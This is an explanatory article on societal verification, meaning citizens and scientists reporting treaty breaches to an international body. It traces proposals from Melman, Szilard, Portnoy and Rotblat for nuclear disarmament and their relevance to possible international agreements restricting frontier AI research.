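# Societal verification: citizens and researchers reporting breaches of arms control and AI agreements

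## What is societal verification, and why add it to inspection?

Societal verification relies on a country's own people to detect and report treaty violations. For example, a technician might learn that an employer is building a banned weapon, or a farmer might notice guarded trucks arriving at a disused mine, and tell an international body, which then investigates. The idea comes from the nuclear disarmament debates of the 1950s. Researchers have recently returned to it for possible agreements on artificial intelligence (AI), because foreign inspectors would have much less to look at in AI research than at a missile base or a nuclear plant.

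Verification in general means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps an agreement. Governments want it because a state that scraps its weapons while a rival hides some may end up worse off than if neither had signed anything. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect the same problem with AI, where states may refuse to limit their own development if they cannot trust others to limit theirs. The evidence can be indirect. If a state turns inspectors away, other states can presume that it has something to hide, and Baker and colleagues point out that nuclear non-proliferation already works this way.

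### What inspectors and satellites miss

Most arms control rests on some mix of inspection and remote monitoring. In an inspection, staff of an international body (the inspectorate) visit a site and may measure materials, read records and question the people who work there. They can learn a great deal about a building once inside, but they mostly go where the host government has told them there is something to inspect. The standard example is Iraq, where inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visited declared nuclear sites during the 1980s while the government ran a secret weapons programme alongside them. The world learned the extent of that programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. The physicist and disarmament campaigner Joseph Rotblat (1993), in *Societal Verification*, took the Iraqi disclosures as proof that the agency's safeguards were inadequate.

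States monitor each other remotely with their own satellites, sensors and other equipment, known as national technical means. Arms control treaties from SALT I, the American–Soviet agreement of 1972, to New START, signed in 2010, authorise these methods and forbid the parties to interfere with them (Scher 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*). A satellite can count missile silos, which are large, fixed and slow to build, but it cannot count the warheads under a missile's nose cone or show what the people in an office block are working on.

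Wider inspection rights only partly close the gap. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member state can demand a short-notice "challenge" inspection of any facility in any other member state, which has no right to refuse. According to Scher, no government has ever used this power. A government willing to use it would still need a reason to pick one building out of the millions in a large country, and someone who works in the building or lives nearby may be able to provide that reason.

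### Reporting by the population

Rotblat defined societal verification as a system for monitoring compliance with treaties, and detecting attempts to break them, "by means other than technological verification". It would involve the whole community or broad groups within it, whereas technical verification relies on small teams of specialists. He wanted both, because he judged that technical methods were already good enough to verify cuts in nuclear arsenals to a few per cent of their size at the time, but not their complete elimination. For other weapons, he wrote, governments generally accept checks that are 90 to 95 per cent effective. In a world without nuclear weapons, a state that had hidden even a few could blackmail all the others, so the margin of error would have to be close to zero.

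The people who might report a violation are either insiders or members of the public. Insiders learn of a violation by working on it or near it, and they include accountants and guards as well as weapons designers. An insider who deliberately discloses wrongdoing to someone able to act on it is a whistleblower. Whistleblowers can often say exactly what is happening and where, but they run a high risk because few others could have known. Members of the public see only indirect signs, such as new power lines, sealed trucks or a neighbour who will no longer talk about work. They are far more numerous and much harder to trace, but most of what they notice will have an innocent explanation.

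Rotblat made the distinction a little differently. He used "citizen's reporting" for every citizen's right and duty to report violations to an international authority, an idea close to what the American engineer Seymour Melman had called "inspection by the people" in 1958. He used "whistle blowing" for scientists and technologists keeping watch on their own field, including those who have no part in a secret project but notice that a colleague has changed jobs or stopped publishing.

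Both groups differ from spies. A foreign agent serves one government, which may keep the information to itself or distort it. A citizen reporting under a treaty would do so lawfully, to a body that all the parties had agreed to. Baker and colleagues also treat whistleblower programmes and national intelligence as separate methods, and fault intelligence work for being more adversarial and harder for third parties to check.

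### A right, protection and a duty

Proposals for societal verification often run together three legal ideas that can exist apart.

A right to report means the law allows a person to pass on information about a violation. This would be a large change for secret military work, because giving such information to a foreign body is a serious crime in most countries.

Protection means that nobody may punish a person for reporting. Without it, the right to report can be worth little, because an engineer who is free to speak may still lose a job, a security clearance or a career.

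A duty to report is a legal obligation, written into a treaty and national law, to pass on knowledge of a violation. Under such a duty, a person breaks the law by staying silent rather than by reporting.

The lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn drafted an early proposal, quoted by Rotblat, to revise the United Nations Charter so that anyone with information about a violation would have to report it immediately. The draft forbade every nation to penalise people for reporting, and provided for rewards and for asylum for them and their families. Existing schemes are usually narrower. The US financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, runs a whistleblower programme that pays people 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties their information helps to collect. It also offers anonymity and protection from retaliation, but does not require anyone to report. Scher suggests the programme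 as a model for AI and puts the total paid since 2010 at more than $2 billion.

Rotblat thought that reporting a breach would no longer carry the stigma of disloyalty once national and international law required it, because the person reporting would be obeying their own country's law. But a legal duty to report can also discourage reporting. Someone who has known about a secret project for two years without reporting it has already broken the law, and may decide that it is safer to keep quiet.

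### Why exposure might deter

The general argument for societal verification has three steps. First, large violations need many people. Rotblat argued that hiding a nuclear arsenal or building a new one takes specialised skills and complex facilities, so a cheating government has to let many of its own citizens know about some part of the work. Second, any of these people could report it, and a few genuine reports would be enough to start an investigation, even if no report proved a violation by itself. Third, a government that expects exposure has less reason to begin, because it would risk the treaty's penalties long before it had a usable weapon.

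Each step can fail. A government can divide a project so that most people working on it never learn its purpose. It can choose loyal staff and frighten the rest. And the threat of exposure deters a government only if it believes the inspectorate will act on reports. Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes as unclear, largely because it depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. Rotblat also worried about trivial reports and hoaxes, which a government planning to cheat might organise to discredit the system.

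A lack of reports is at least weak evidence that nothing is wrong in an open society, where people can criticise the state and contact foreigners without serious reprisal. In a closed society, we would expect silence whether or not the government was cheating. Real countries lie somewhere between the two.

### What an agreement on AI research would forbid

For AI, the problem starts with proposals to halt or slow the development of superintelligence, meaning AI systems far more capable than people. Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, works from a draft international agreement that Scher and several colleagues published in 2025. Its two main parts are controls on AI chips and restrictions on research. It needs both because AI progress depends on computing power, data and algorithms. If governments capped only computing power, researchers would keep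 finding ways to get more out of the chips they had.

Restricted AI research is the research that such an agreement would ban. In the draft, this is mainly work likely to advance the most capable, or "frontier", systems, and possibly research into better AI chips. Scher adds that governments might want to ban work that would undermine the checks, such as methods for training a model on computers scattered over many places. Other research could continue under monitoring, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could keep offering their existing models to customers. Scher deliberately leaves open where the boundary should be. This is a problem for a reporting system, because people can only report violations they recognise. Workers at a warhead factory know what a warhead is, but an experiment with a forbidden training method might look to a colleague much like an experiment with a permitted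 one.

Research also leaves fewer physical traces than missiles or reactors. A reactor gives off heat and consumes fuel, and a new missile needs test flights that other countries can track. Scher writes that chips and data centres are the only input to AI with a notable physical footprint, and that a research project can get by with relatively few chips. Its result may be a few pages of code.

AI research still leaves some traces. Many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who want to advance the most capable systems eventually have to run larger experiments, which are easier to detect. They also tend to write down what they try. Investigators could obtain those records with a search warrant, but they would first need to know where to search.

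This is why plans for verifying AI agreements give people such a prominent role. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification for AI projects that use thousands of chips for months. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that record data such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Satellite images are only a supplement. A determined state could probably get round the technical layers until engineers develop them much further, whereas a whistleblower programme needs no new technology. Scher lists 28 possible methods for checking research restrictions and places whistleblowers first among those aimed at covert projects, meaning prohibited work hidden from inspectors.

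These are expert judgements about a system that nobody has tried. Baker and colleagues drew on existing literature and 18 expert interviews, and Scher calls the ranking an informal weighing of costs and benefits. The nuclear comparison may also weaken over time. Scher expects AI systems to carry out a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement enters into force. A secret project that relied mostly on AI systems would have fewer people who could expose it. However, inspectors could monitor AI systems far more closely than anyone would accept for human employees.

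### Where AI agreements stood in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no treaty restricts AI research, so no treaty requires anyone to report it. But some leaders in the AI industry are now publicly asking for some kind of slowdown.

In the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026) reported more than 1,200 signatures a day later, and SmarterX later counted more than 1,300, including those of OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei. The signatories wanted the means to slow down if necessary and did not ask for a halt.

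Amodei has since gone further, proposing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's, and that companies in democracies agree on common limits. Democratic governments would then seek coordination with authoritarian ones while "taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he outlined legislation that would include limits on how fast AI systems may improve their own successors. He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. His plan is much milder than the ban Scher has in mind, but a company could secretly break these limits, as it could a ban.

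Governments have moved more slowly. A summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Washington on 25 September produced no binding agreement on AI (Mills, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, 2026). The two sides did agree to discuss the technology's risks and benefits and to set up a communication channel (Slashdot, relaying Reuters, *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI*, 2026). A few days later, Trump and six AI companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino describes as voluntary (*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026).

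After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, by 28 November, neither government had explained how this would work in practice.

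On 23 November, United Nations Secretary-General António Guterres made a broader request, urging member states to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, under independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common methods to evaluate and verify those risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

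## What did Seymour Melman and his contemporaries propose?

Seymour Melman's "inspection by the people" came out of a Columbia University study that began in January 1957, when the United States and the Soviet Union were developing long-range missiles. In *Inspection for Disarmament*, Melman (1958) asked whether any inspection system could assure the parties to a sweeping disarmament treaty that nobody was cheating. He wrote the general report and commissioned papers from specialists on subjects such as aerial photography, government budgets, rocket fuel and germ warfare. He also set up three "evasion teams" to work out how to get around the inspections.

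The contributors used only published information. They took the United States as their model country and assumed a treaty that banned the production of all major weapons, to test inspection under severe conditions. Melman called even an imperfect inspection system workable if it made evasion extremely difficult, and he concluded that such systems were possible. But he did not think inspecting factories and equipment would be enough.

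### The labour behind a secret missile force

Melman first estimated what a government would have to build for cheating to be worthwhile. He put it at 200 to 400 large missiles, enough to devastate any of the world's larger territories, assuming that about half failed or were shot down. He then calculated the labour needed to build them. An intercontinental missile cost about $2 million to produce in quantity, excluding research, new factories and the warhead. At $5 an hour for labour and its overheads, each missile took 400,000 hours of work, or 200 man-years of 2,000 hours each. The whole force would take 40,000 to 80,000 man-years. Melman thought that violators would want to finish in about two years, which would require 20,000 to 40,000 people working full time.

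These people would need a wide range of skills, because a large missile had 20,000 to 30,000 parts to make, test, assemble, transport and store.

The estimate is a rough measure of the labour needed to build a missile, not of how many people would know about it. Melman converted the missile's full production cost into working hours, including the hours of people who produced the raw materials and electricity, most of whom would not know they were helping to build a missile. He also pointed out that many firms do not tell workers what a part is for, and that the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, had done the same on a large scale.

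However, his argument requires only that a few people know about a violation and report it. A violator has to keep every stage of production secret, because inspectors need to find only some of them.

### What inspecting equipment would miss

Some of the technical papers were encouraging. Monitoring stations could detect nuclear tests, and radar could detect high-altitude missile tests. The gyroscopes in a long-range missile needed parts accurate to millionths of an inch, which few factories could make, so inspectors could watch those factories.

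Other parts of a missile were much harder to control. An engineer could build the guidance electronics from components sold in radio shops, and most rocket fuels came from ordinary commercial chemicals. The direct cost of the missiles, $400 million to $800 million over two years, was small enough for a government to hide in its budget. Aircraft could find large factories but not finished missiles in camouflaged sites. Walter Levison, who wrote the paper on aerial inspection, compared finding underground launch sites to spotting manhole covers from 50,000 feet.

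Weapons built before the treaty posed another problem, because a government could declare most of its missiles and hide the rest. Two contributors, Cyrus Derman and Morton Klein, tested a possible check by trying to estimate the past output of a factory in the American Midwest from the resources it had used. They found that the error could be too large for the method to verify a declared stockpile. Melman called the problem "substantially unsolved".

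Melman's estimates for technical inspection in the United States alone add up to roughly 15,000 to 31,000 field staff, not counting administrators, and hiring more inspectors would not have solved these problems. Secret arms production in Weimar Germany and British-ruled Palestine had also convinced him that organisers with official backing and public sympathy could evade inspectors who looked only at materials and machines. He wanted the public to report violators instead of protecting them.

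### Melman's design

Melman wanted the disarmament treaty to include a clause giving the citizens of every participating country an explicit legal duty to report violations to the international inspectorate. He did not set a penalty for failing to report.

Next, the inspectorate would explain the treaty to the public. Governments would guarantee it a minimum amount of airtime and newspaper space, and its staff could take part in the work of local universities. The inspectorate would present the treaty as humanity's protection against mutual extermination, and a violation as a crime against humanity. Melman hoped this would give people a loyalty across national borders, so that a government could not easily justify a secret weapons programme by appealing to patriotism.

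The inspectorate would also publish a list of suspicious signs, such as the use of certain machines, parts made to unusual tolerances, military work in university workshops and particular kinds of accident. The list would partly address the problem of workers not knowing what they were making. A machinist who never saw a missile could still notice that a gyroscope part had to be far more precise than any airliner required. The list would need constant revision because Melman expected some specialised equipment to become common in civilian industry.

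People would mail their reports to a published address in the capital. To check that the post was safe, the inspectorate would regularly mail itself letters and packages from all over the country. If any failed to arrive or showed signs of tampering, the inspectorate would suspect someone was trying to block reports. Melman suggested using the chemistry of inks, papers and adhesives to design suitable envelopes. The test would work only if the authorities could not tell the inspectorate's letters from genuine ones, and it would not show whether the police were secretly recording who posted letters to that address.

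Finally, the inspectorate would automatically protect anyone who reported secret production. This could include temporary security at home and help moving to another country. Melman thought courts outside the national legal systems might have to try violations, but he left the details to lawyers. He did not explain how an international body would protect someone from the police of a hostile government.

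Reports would be of little use unless the inspectorate could follow them up, so Melman wanted it to have unrestricted access to places and people. He expected the risk of exposure to deter some violations, and he was encouraged by a poll in which majorities in six non-communist countries favoured a duty to report.

The three evasion teams exposed a weakness in Melman's argument that any serious violation would need a huge workforce. They agreed that secretly producing complex weapons would be very difficult, but one team thought that a government could hide existing weapons while disarmament was being phased in. Melman accepted that this was the evasion most likely to succeed. Some of the hidden systems might need as few as six people to operate, compared with the tens of thousands he estimated for production. He replied that six people could not conduct a military campaign without wider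 support, and that the final defence was a society in which most people found such an act unthinkable. This is a much weaker safeguard than the need for a huge workforce.

### The Soviet exception

Melman doubted that his system would work in the Soviet Union and its allies. The system assumed an open society, and he judged that the conditions for openness existed in those countries only to a limited degree. If that continued, inspection "would have to be based almost entirely upon monitoring by the inspectorate".

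He also recognised that a government ruling by terror might be able to keep a project secret even if its people resented it. His only hope was that the presence of international inspectors and their repeated appeals for help might gradually make people more willing to cooperate.

This was a serious concession, because Americans most wanted to check the Soviet Union. Inspectors in the United States could already use trade journals and detailed industrial statistics. Melman wrote that nothing comparable was available for Soviet industry, so citizens' reports would have been more valuable there, but also harder to get.

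The political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool was a little more hopeful. He argued in Daedalus' *Arms Control* (1960) that propaganda for inspection could restrict the government that issued it. If Soviet leaders regularly told their citizens to cooperate with inspectors, and Soviet law and Communist Party resolutions repeated the message, a secret violation would be harder to organise because some officials and technicians would take the message seriously.

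Pool's example was an American exhibition of consumer goods in Moscow. Soviet propagandists responded by displaying Soviet cars, televisions and housing, which encouraged their own public to expect such things. But wanting a television is much safer than reporting a secret weapons plant. Pool called it "fantastic" to picture Soviet leaders lecturing their people on the duty to help inspectors, although he thought partial steps towards this would be useful.

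### Threatening, protecting and paying people who report

Lewis Bohn independently developed a similar idea, which he called "psychological inspection". His RAND paper *Psychological inspection* (1960) recommended looking for violations "in people, not in places". Inspectors would concentrate on people at various levels who might know of a breach. Bohn saw this as a supplement to physical inspection that could cover many kinds of forbidden activity, because it did not depend on each one producing a distinctive object.

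Bohn was also stricter than Melman about the duty to report. According to *Arms Control Procedure* (Portnoy, 1971), a review of these proposals for a seminar at Cornell University, Bohn suggested national laws that would make it a crime not to report a violation. The threat of prosecution might give a reluctant witness a reason to speak, or an excuse for having done so. But the country's own prosecutors would presumably enforce these laws, and they would have little reason to do so if their government was the violator.

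Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn put more of the obligation on governments in the clause they drafted for a revised United Nations Charter. It banned punishing people who reported breaches and offered them rewards and asylum. These commitments were more specific than Melman's broad promise of protection, although a hostile state could still break them.

Leo Szilard, a physicist who had worked on the Manhattan Project, argued in *On Disarmament* (1961) that no treaty could anticipate every method of cheating, and he did not think a treaty should try to specify how countries must show their compliance. The United States, the Soviet Union and China could each end disarmament by withdrawing, so if they valued the agreement, each would have to convince the others that it was keeping its word. Each could choose how to do so.

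Szilard proposed that the US president appeal to the public on television and radio and in the newspapers. The president would warn that over-zealous government agencies might commit secret violations, and would say that citizens had a patriotic duty to find them and report them to an international commission. Anyone who revealed a major violation would receive $1 million, tax-free, from the president's contingency fund, and could take the money abroad and live there in luxury.

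This plan suits a violation by a rogue agency, which Melman had also considered possible. It works less well if the president ordered the violation, because the president would also control the reward. Szilard also noted that Americans might lose interest if they kept searching and found nothing, and that Soviet citizens might not believe an agency would dare to defy their government's orders.

### Szilard's game of hidden bombs

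To keep people alert, Szilard suggested a game in which the US government would hide some of its own bombs and rockets. Committees of three to seven people would each hide one, and could lie, cheat and threaten to keep its location secret. They would receive a bonus equal to their regular salary for each year the weapon stayed hidden. Citizens who found a weapon would receive a substantial reward.

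For every hidden weapon, the government would give the international commission a sealed, numbered envelope describing where and how it was hidden. It would add similar envelopes containing blank paper, so that nobody could tell from the number of envelopes how many weapons were in the game. When a citizen reported a weapon, the government would identify the matching envelope. If no envelope matched, the weapon was illegal.

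Other countries could measure how well the public was finding hidden weapons by opening a random sample of, say, 50 envelopes. If the government had deposited 1,000 envelopes and 10 of the 50 described a real weapon, that would suggest about 200 weapons in the game. If citizens had found 100 of them in the first year, a hidden weapon would have had roughly an even chance of going undiscovered that year. Szilard argued that an illegal weapon would be just as likely to be found, because the committees in the game were already free to use every available trick.

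The game is attractive because it would test public reporting before anyone had to rely on it. It could also make reporting less frightening, because a citizen who found a bomb would not know whether it was illegal or part of the game. But the comparison with a real violation is too optimistic, because the president would have publicly encouraged people to expose the game's weapons, whereas a government that was seriously cheating could use its security services and the fear of prison to deter reporting. Szilard's test would therefore show how often people found hidden weapons when it was safe to report them.

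He also suggested allowing other countries to employ American citizens as plainclothes inspectors, with badges and immunity from arrest. Their names would go to the international commission, which would give the US government a small random sample of the names each year so the FBI could check that those inspectors were not engaged in subversion.

### Telephones, offices and household radios

Several writers proposed alternatives to reporting by post, and Portnoy later compared them. Bohn suggested telephone offices throughout each country, so that people could report anonymously even if the authorities were tapping the lines. Szilard preferred offices where people could arrive with their families, give a statement and receive asylum. Investigators could have questioned them more easily there, but a government could have seen who went in unless it had agreed not to watch the entrances.

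Johan Galtung, a Norwegian sociologist and one of the founders of peace research, called his version "popular inspection". In a 1967 article he asked scientists to design a free radio transmitter and receiver for every household, tuned to the international authority's wavelength, so that people could report from home and hear from the authority directly. However, radio signals can be jammed or traced, and a government would have to let foreigners set up a private radio link to its entire population.

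Galtung's article also covered a survey of Norwegians, most of whom supported the idea. Its full title, as listed in *Essays in Peace Research*, is "Popular Inspection of Disarmament Processes: The Reaction of a Norwegian Population Sample".

Portnoy thought telephone offices, asylum offices and household radios intruded on national sovereignty more than necessary. He preferred Melman's proposal to use the post, with test letters, which was less ambitious but relied on a service that already existed everywhere.

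### Khrushchev's acceptance

In September 1960, a scientist asked Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev whether he would agree to make the whole population an inspection force that reported disarmament violations to an international agency. Khrushchev publicly agreed, giving his solemn assurance on behalf of the Soviet government and saying he was "ready to undersign such a proposal at any time". Portnoy took the exchange from a *New York Times* report of 27 September.

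Szilard raised the subject with Khrushchev on 5 October and held further private conversations in Moscow that December. He came away convinced that the Soviet government would seriously consider creating the conditions in which its citizens could report violations. He was less sure that it could succeed, though he expected further study to show that it could.

Khrushchev's statement gave Western diplomats something to quote and showed that a Soviet leader could endorse the principle without obvious embarrassment. But it was an oral answer to a general question, with no draft treaty and no change to the Soviet laws that severely punished revealing state secrets. It also fell well short of the repeated instructions to the Soviet public that Pool had in mind.

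There is little sign that anyone followed up the idea of inspection by the people. Portnoy consulted a 1968 book by David Wainhouse that tried to cover every verification procedure discussed in disarmament negotiations since the Second World War, and found no hint of it. The West never gave Khrushchev a draft agreement to test his offer, so we cannot know whether he would have signed one. Even if he had, it would still have been unclear whether Soviet citizens could safely use their new right, a question Szilard had raised.

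### Portnoy's four conditions

By 1971, politicians and academics had almost entirely dropped the idea. Portnoy thought it deserved another look because the United States and the Soviet Union were then negotiating over nuclear missiles in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). He argued that a reporting system needs four things:

- **Willingness:** enough people must be prepared to report.
- **A secure channel:** they must have a safe and accessible way to reach the authority.
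- **Knowledge:** willing people must be likely to learn of a violation and recognise it.
- **An authority able to check:** the body that receives reports must be able to find out whether they are true.

Portnoy expected willingness to be the hardest to secure, and he doubted that Bohn's criminal law would help much. In a cheating state, the law would require citizens to report the violation, but the government would plainly want them to keep silent. Following Galtung, Portnoy predicted that most people would do nothing, especially if changed circumstances seemed to justify the violation. He had similar doubts about rewards and resettlement, since a hostile government could stop the money from arriving or the family from leaving. He put more faith in persuading people that the treaty served their own interests and their country's.

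He suggested a compromise that governments might find easier to accept. Citizens could write freely to the authority, but each government could veto the authority's messages to the public. The veto would reassure a government that feared foreign propaganda, but it would also let a cheating government block the information people needed to recognise a violation.

The number of people who would know about a violation depended on the treaty. Portnoy considered an agreement that froze each side's forces at more than 1,000 launchers on land and more than 500 at sea. Neither side could add enough weapons to upset that balance without many thousands of its citizens knowing. But if a treaty abolished all nuclear weapons, a small group of scientists and politicians might threaten it with three or four suitcase bombs. This is a problem for Rotblat's later case, because he wanted societal verification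 above all for the complete elimination of nuclear weapons.

Portnoy also questioned the assumption that people who worked on a weapon would know what it was. Earlier advocates had pointed out that even the V-2, a relatively simple German rocket of the Second World War, had more than 80,000 parts. He asked how many of the people making those parts would realise they were contributing to a violation, and suspected the number would be particularly small in the Soviet Union. His remedy was Melman's list of suspicious signs, plus advertisements in technical journals.

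On the fourth condition, he worried that mistaken or deliberately false reports could overwhelm the authority or set off repeated international crises. He proposed screening reports in three steps, based on how European institutions handled human rights complaints.

Despite these doubts, Portnoy thought citizens could detect weapons research and production better than satellites could. Governments could already detect many weapons tests and deployments from a distance, but research and production took place indoors, in far too many buildings to inspect. This work also required skilled staff, who might notice a new weapon before anyone tested it. Their reports would alert negotiators while governments had invested little in the weapon and might still agree to give it up. Portnoy preferred this to banning all military research, because such research overlapped too much with civilian science.

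### A trial on multiple-warhead missiles

Portnoy proposed trying the system on multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs, which allow one missile to send several warheads to different targets. MIRVs worried arms control experts because a country could greatly increase its striking power without building more missiles. It might then be tempted to attack first and destroy its opponent's missiles on the ground.

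MIRVs were also very hard to verify, because satellites cannot see inside a missile. Inspectors would have to get within a few feet of the missile, and its owner could change the warheads before the inspectors arrived. The United States had already begun to deploy MIRVs, while the Soviet Union was still testing its own.

Under Portnoy's plan, the two countries would ban testing and deployment. National technical means would detect tests, and citizens would help detect deployment. Newspapers in both countries would regularly print the agreement, and a small SALT subcommittee would publicise it, subject to a veto by either government. Each country would plant test letters in the other's postal system. Staff borrowed from the United Nations would receive and sort the reports. Each side would compare the reports about the other with its own intelligence, and could then raise any serious concerns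 at the talks.

Portnoy gave citizens' reports only a supporting role. He relied mainly on the test ban to restrain the Soviet Union, since it could not confidently deploy a system it had not finished testing. For the United States, he relied mainly on congressional debates, published budgets and the press.

The missile example was a hard case for citizen reporting. The military crews and technicians who handled a missile were the people most likely to know how many warheads it carried, and Melman had warned that military discipline could help keep a secret programme hidden. An ordinary citizen living near the base could not tell from the silo whether the missile inside carried one warhead or three.

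The two governments never tried Portnoy's plan. The SALT I agreements did not restrict MIRVs, which both countries went on to deploy in large numbers.

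## What did Joseph Rotblat add, and what became of it in treaty drafts?

Joseph Rotblat took up citizen reporting in 1992, when the end of the Cold War had made it realistic to discuss abolishing nuclear weapons. He did so because he did not think inspectors alone could verify abolition. He blamed the Cold War and the declining standing of the United Nations for the long neglect of citizen reporting. Al-Sayed, Glaser and Mian (2023), in *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century*, add that American fears of spying worked against it, and that governments had secretly developed aircraft and satellites that could watch large nuclear sites.

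By 1992 the Soviet Union had collapsed, the UN seemed to be recovering its authority, and inspectors were uncovering Iraq's hidden nuclear programme. Rotblat, who had worked on the Manhattan Project and helped found the Pugwash movement of scientists against nuclear weapons, thought the time was right for the idea. He introduced the term "societal verification" in an article that year and described the scheme in a book chapter in 1993.

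### Why 95 per cent was not enough

Rotblat thought 90 to 95 per cent effectiveness was too low for abolishing nuclear weapons, but he did not define effectiveness. If it means the share of weapons that inspectors find, a country with 10,000 warheads could hide 500 of them even at 95 per cent. That would matter a great deal to a rival that had scrapped its last warhead, though perhaps little to one that still had thousands.

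Citizens would have to be very good at exposing violations to close that gap. If inspectors had a 90 per cent chance of catching a violation, and citizens independently exposed half of the violations that inspectors missed, the combined chance of detection would be 95 per cent. To reach 99 per cent, citizens would have to expose nine in ten of the missed violations. Rotblat offered no such estimate. The two methods may also fail in the same cases. For example, a few old warheads in a bunker are hard for inspectors to find and, as Melman had conceded, may need only a handful of people to look after them.

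### A clause in the treaty

Rotblat wanted the treaty abolishing nuclear weapons to include a clause requiring every member state to pass laws making it both a right and a civic duty to report attempted violations to an international authority. Clark and Sohn, Szilard and Bohn had made similar proposals for general disarmament. Rotblat thought the idea had a better chance in a treaty on nuclear weapons alone, partly because people would do all they could to prevent a nuclear war.

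Rotblat expected governments to object that the clause infringed their sovereignty. He replied that every treaty does so to some extent, and cited the British Parliament's acceptance that European Community law took precedence over its own. That example is weaker now, because Britain left the European Union in 2020, partly to end that precedence. Rotblat also argued that the new laws would only back up a promise the government had already made on its citizens' behalf.

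He suggested testing the clause by putting it into every treaty negotiated from then on. Governments did not adopt his suggestion. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which they began signing in January 1993, has no such clause, and neither does the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests.

Rotblat was wary of Szilard's idea of paying people for reports. He would have covered their expenses, but he thought larger rewards might encourage false reports and that people should act from moral conviction. He did allow that money might sometimes help. An engineer who expects never to work again may need much more than expenses, however strong their conviction, so there is a case for compensating people for what they lose, even if rewards attract the wrong people.

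### Scientists watching scientists

Rotblat also wanted scientists and engineers to set up watchdog organisations. These would keep a register of people with relevant skills and note when someone changed jobs or stopped publishing. They would look for universities that started projects without proper justification, teams that hired more young scientists than their declared purpose required, and bulk purchases of certain equipment and materials. Both the watchdogs and international inspectors would have access to plants that enriched uranium or processed spent reactor fuel.

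Missing publications have revealed secret research before. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission. He concluded that the research had become secret and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a bomb programme.

Flyorov was right, but a whole field had gone quiet at once, and one small team would be harder to spot. Suppose a register held 50,000 names, and 5 per cent of them changed jobs or stopped publishing each year. The watchdogs would have 2,500 cases to explain, and a secret project that had hired 50 people would account for only 50 of them. The project would be easier to spot if people with complementary skills all moved to the same town, but a careful government could spread the moves over several years or keep publishing harmless papers under its scientists' names.

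Rotblat expected the watchdogs' task to become easier once weapons laboratories such as Livermore in California had closed or switched to civilian work. While thousands of scientists have legitimate secret jobs, nobody notices when one more stops publishing in journals. The watchdogs would therefore be least useful during disarmament, when a government would have the best opportunity to hide old warheads, and more useful afterwards against attempts to build new ones.

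Rotblat believed scientists could do all this "without appearing to spy on one's colleagues". Some would surely see it as spying anyway. A list of people able to design a bomb would also be valuable to any government that wanted to recruit or kill them.

### Loyalty to mankind

Rotblat knew that changing the law would not be enough, because reporting on one's own government goes against loyalties that most people learn early. He pointed out that these loyalties often protect bullies. Children who tell tales and trade unionists who reveal unfair practices lose their friends, so the stronger members of a group can mistreat the weaker ones without outsiders finding out.

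Rotblat's remedy was a "loyalty to mankind". He argued that people already have several loyalties, and that loyalty to a larger group comes first because the larger group can give all its members more security. Since nuclear war threatened the whole species, he concluded that people needed to extend their loyalty beyond the nation.

The weak point in Rotblat's argument is the link between a group's size and the security it offers. A nation can protect its citizens or imprison them, but mankind has no police force, so a person who puts mankind first may get very little protection in return. Rotblat partly recognised this, since he wanted the UN to have the means to enforce peace. He also described loyalty to mankind as an addition to patriotism, not a replacement for it. That may usually be true, but an engineer who discovers a secret bomb programme has to choose between them.

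Rotblat had the most confidence in scientists, whom he considered already cosmopolitan. He himself left the Manhattan Project in 1944 after learning that Germany was not building a bomb, but nearly all his colleagues stayed.

The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent nuclear experts, doubted in its *Global Fissile Material Report 2009* that scientists in some countries would adopt this outlook while those in others kept making weapons. It expected scientists outside the nuclear-armed states to refuse weapons work and expose it only after their peers in those states had stopped. It concluded that Rotblat's vision "cannot be realized selectively". If so, societal verification could not come first and persuade the nuclear powers to disarm, because it would depend on their already disarming.

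### Would a dictatorship join?

Rotblat thought the treaty could put pressure even on Saddam Hussein's Iraq, though he acknowledged the general view that citizen reporting would not work under a dictatorship. If Iraq joined, it would have to make reporting a legal duty and accept monitoring offices on its territory, which would make it easier for Iraqis to report. If it refused, other states would take this as a declaration that it wanted nuclear weapons and respond with sanctions and strict import controls.

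This leaves out that Iraq belonged to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty throughout the 1980s and cheated. A dictator could pass the law Rotblat wanted, allow the offices to open and then watch who went in. Szilard's offices had the same risk. Rotblat replied that only a few genuine reports would be needed. But the first people to report would have little reason to trust the new law, and others would probably wait to see what happened to them.

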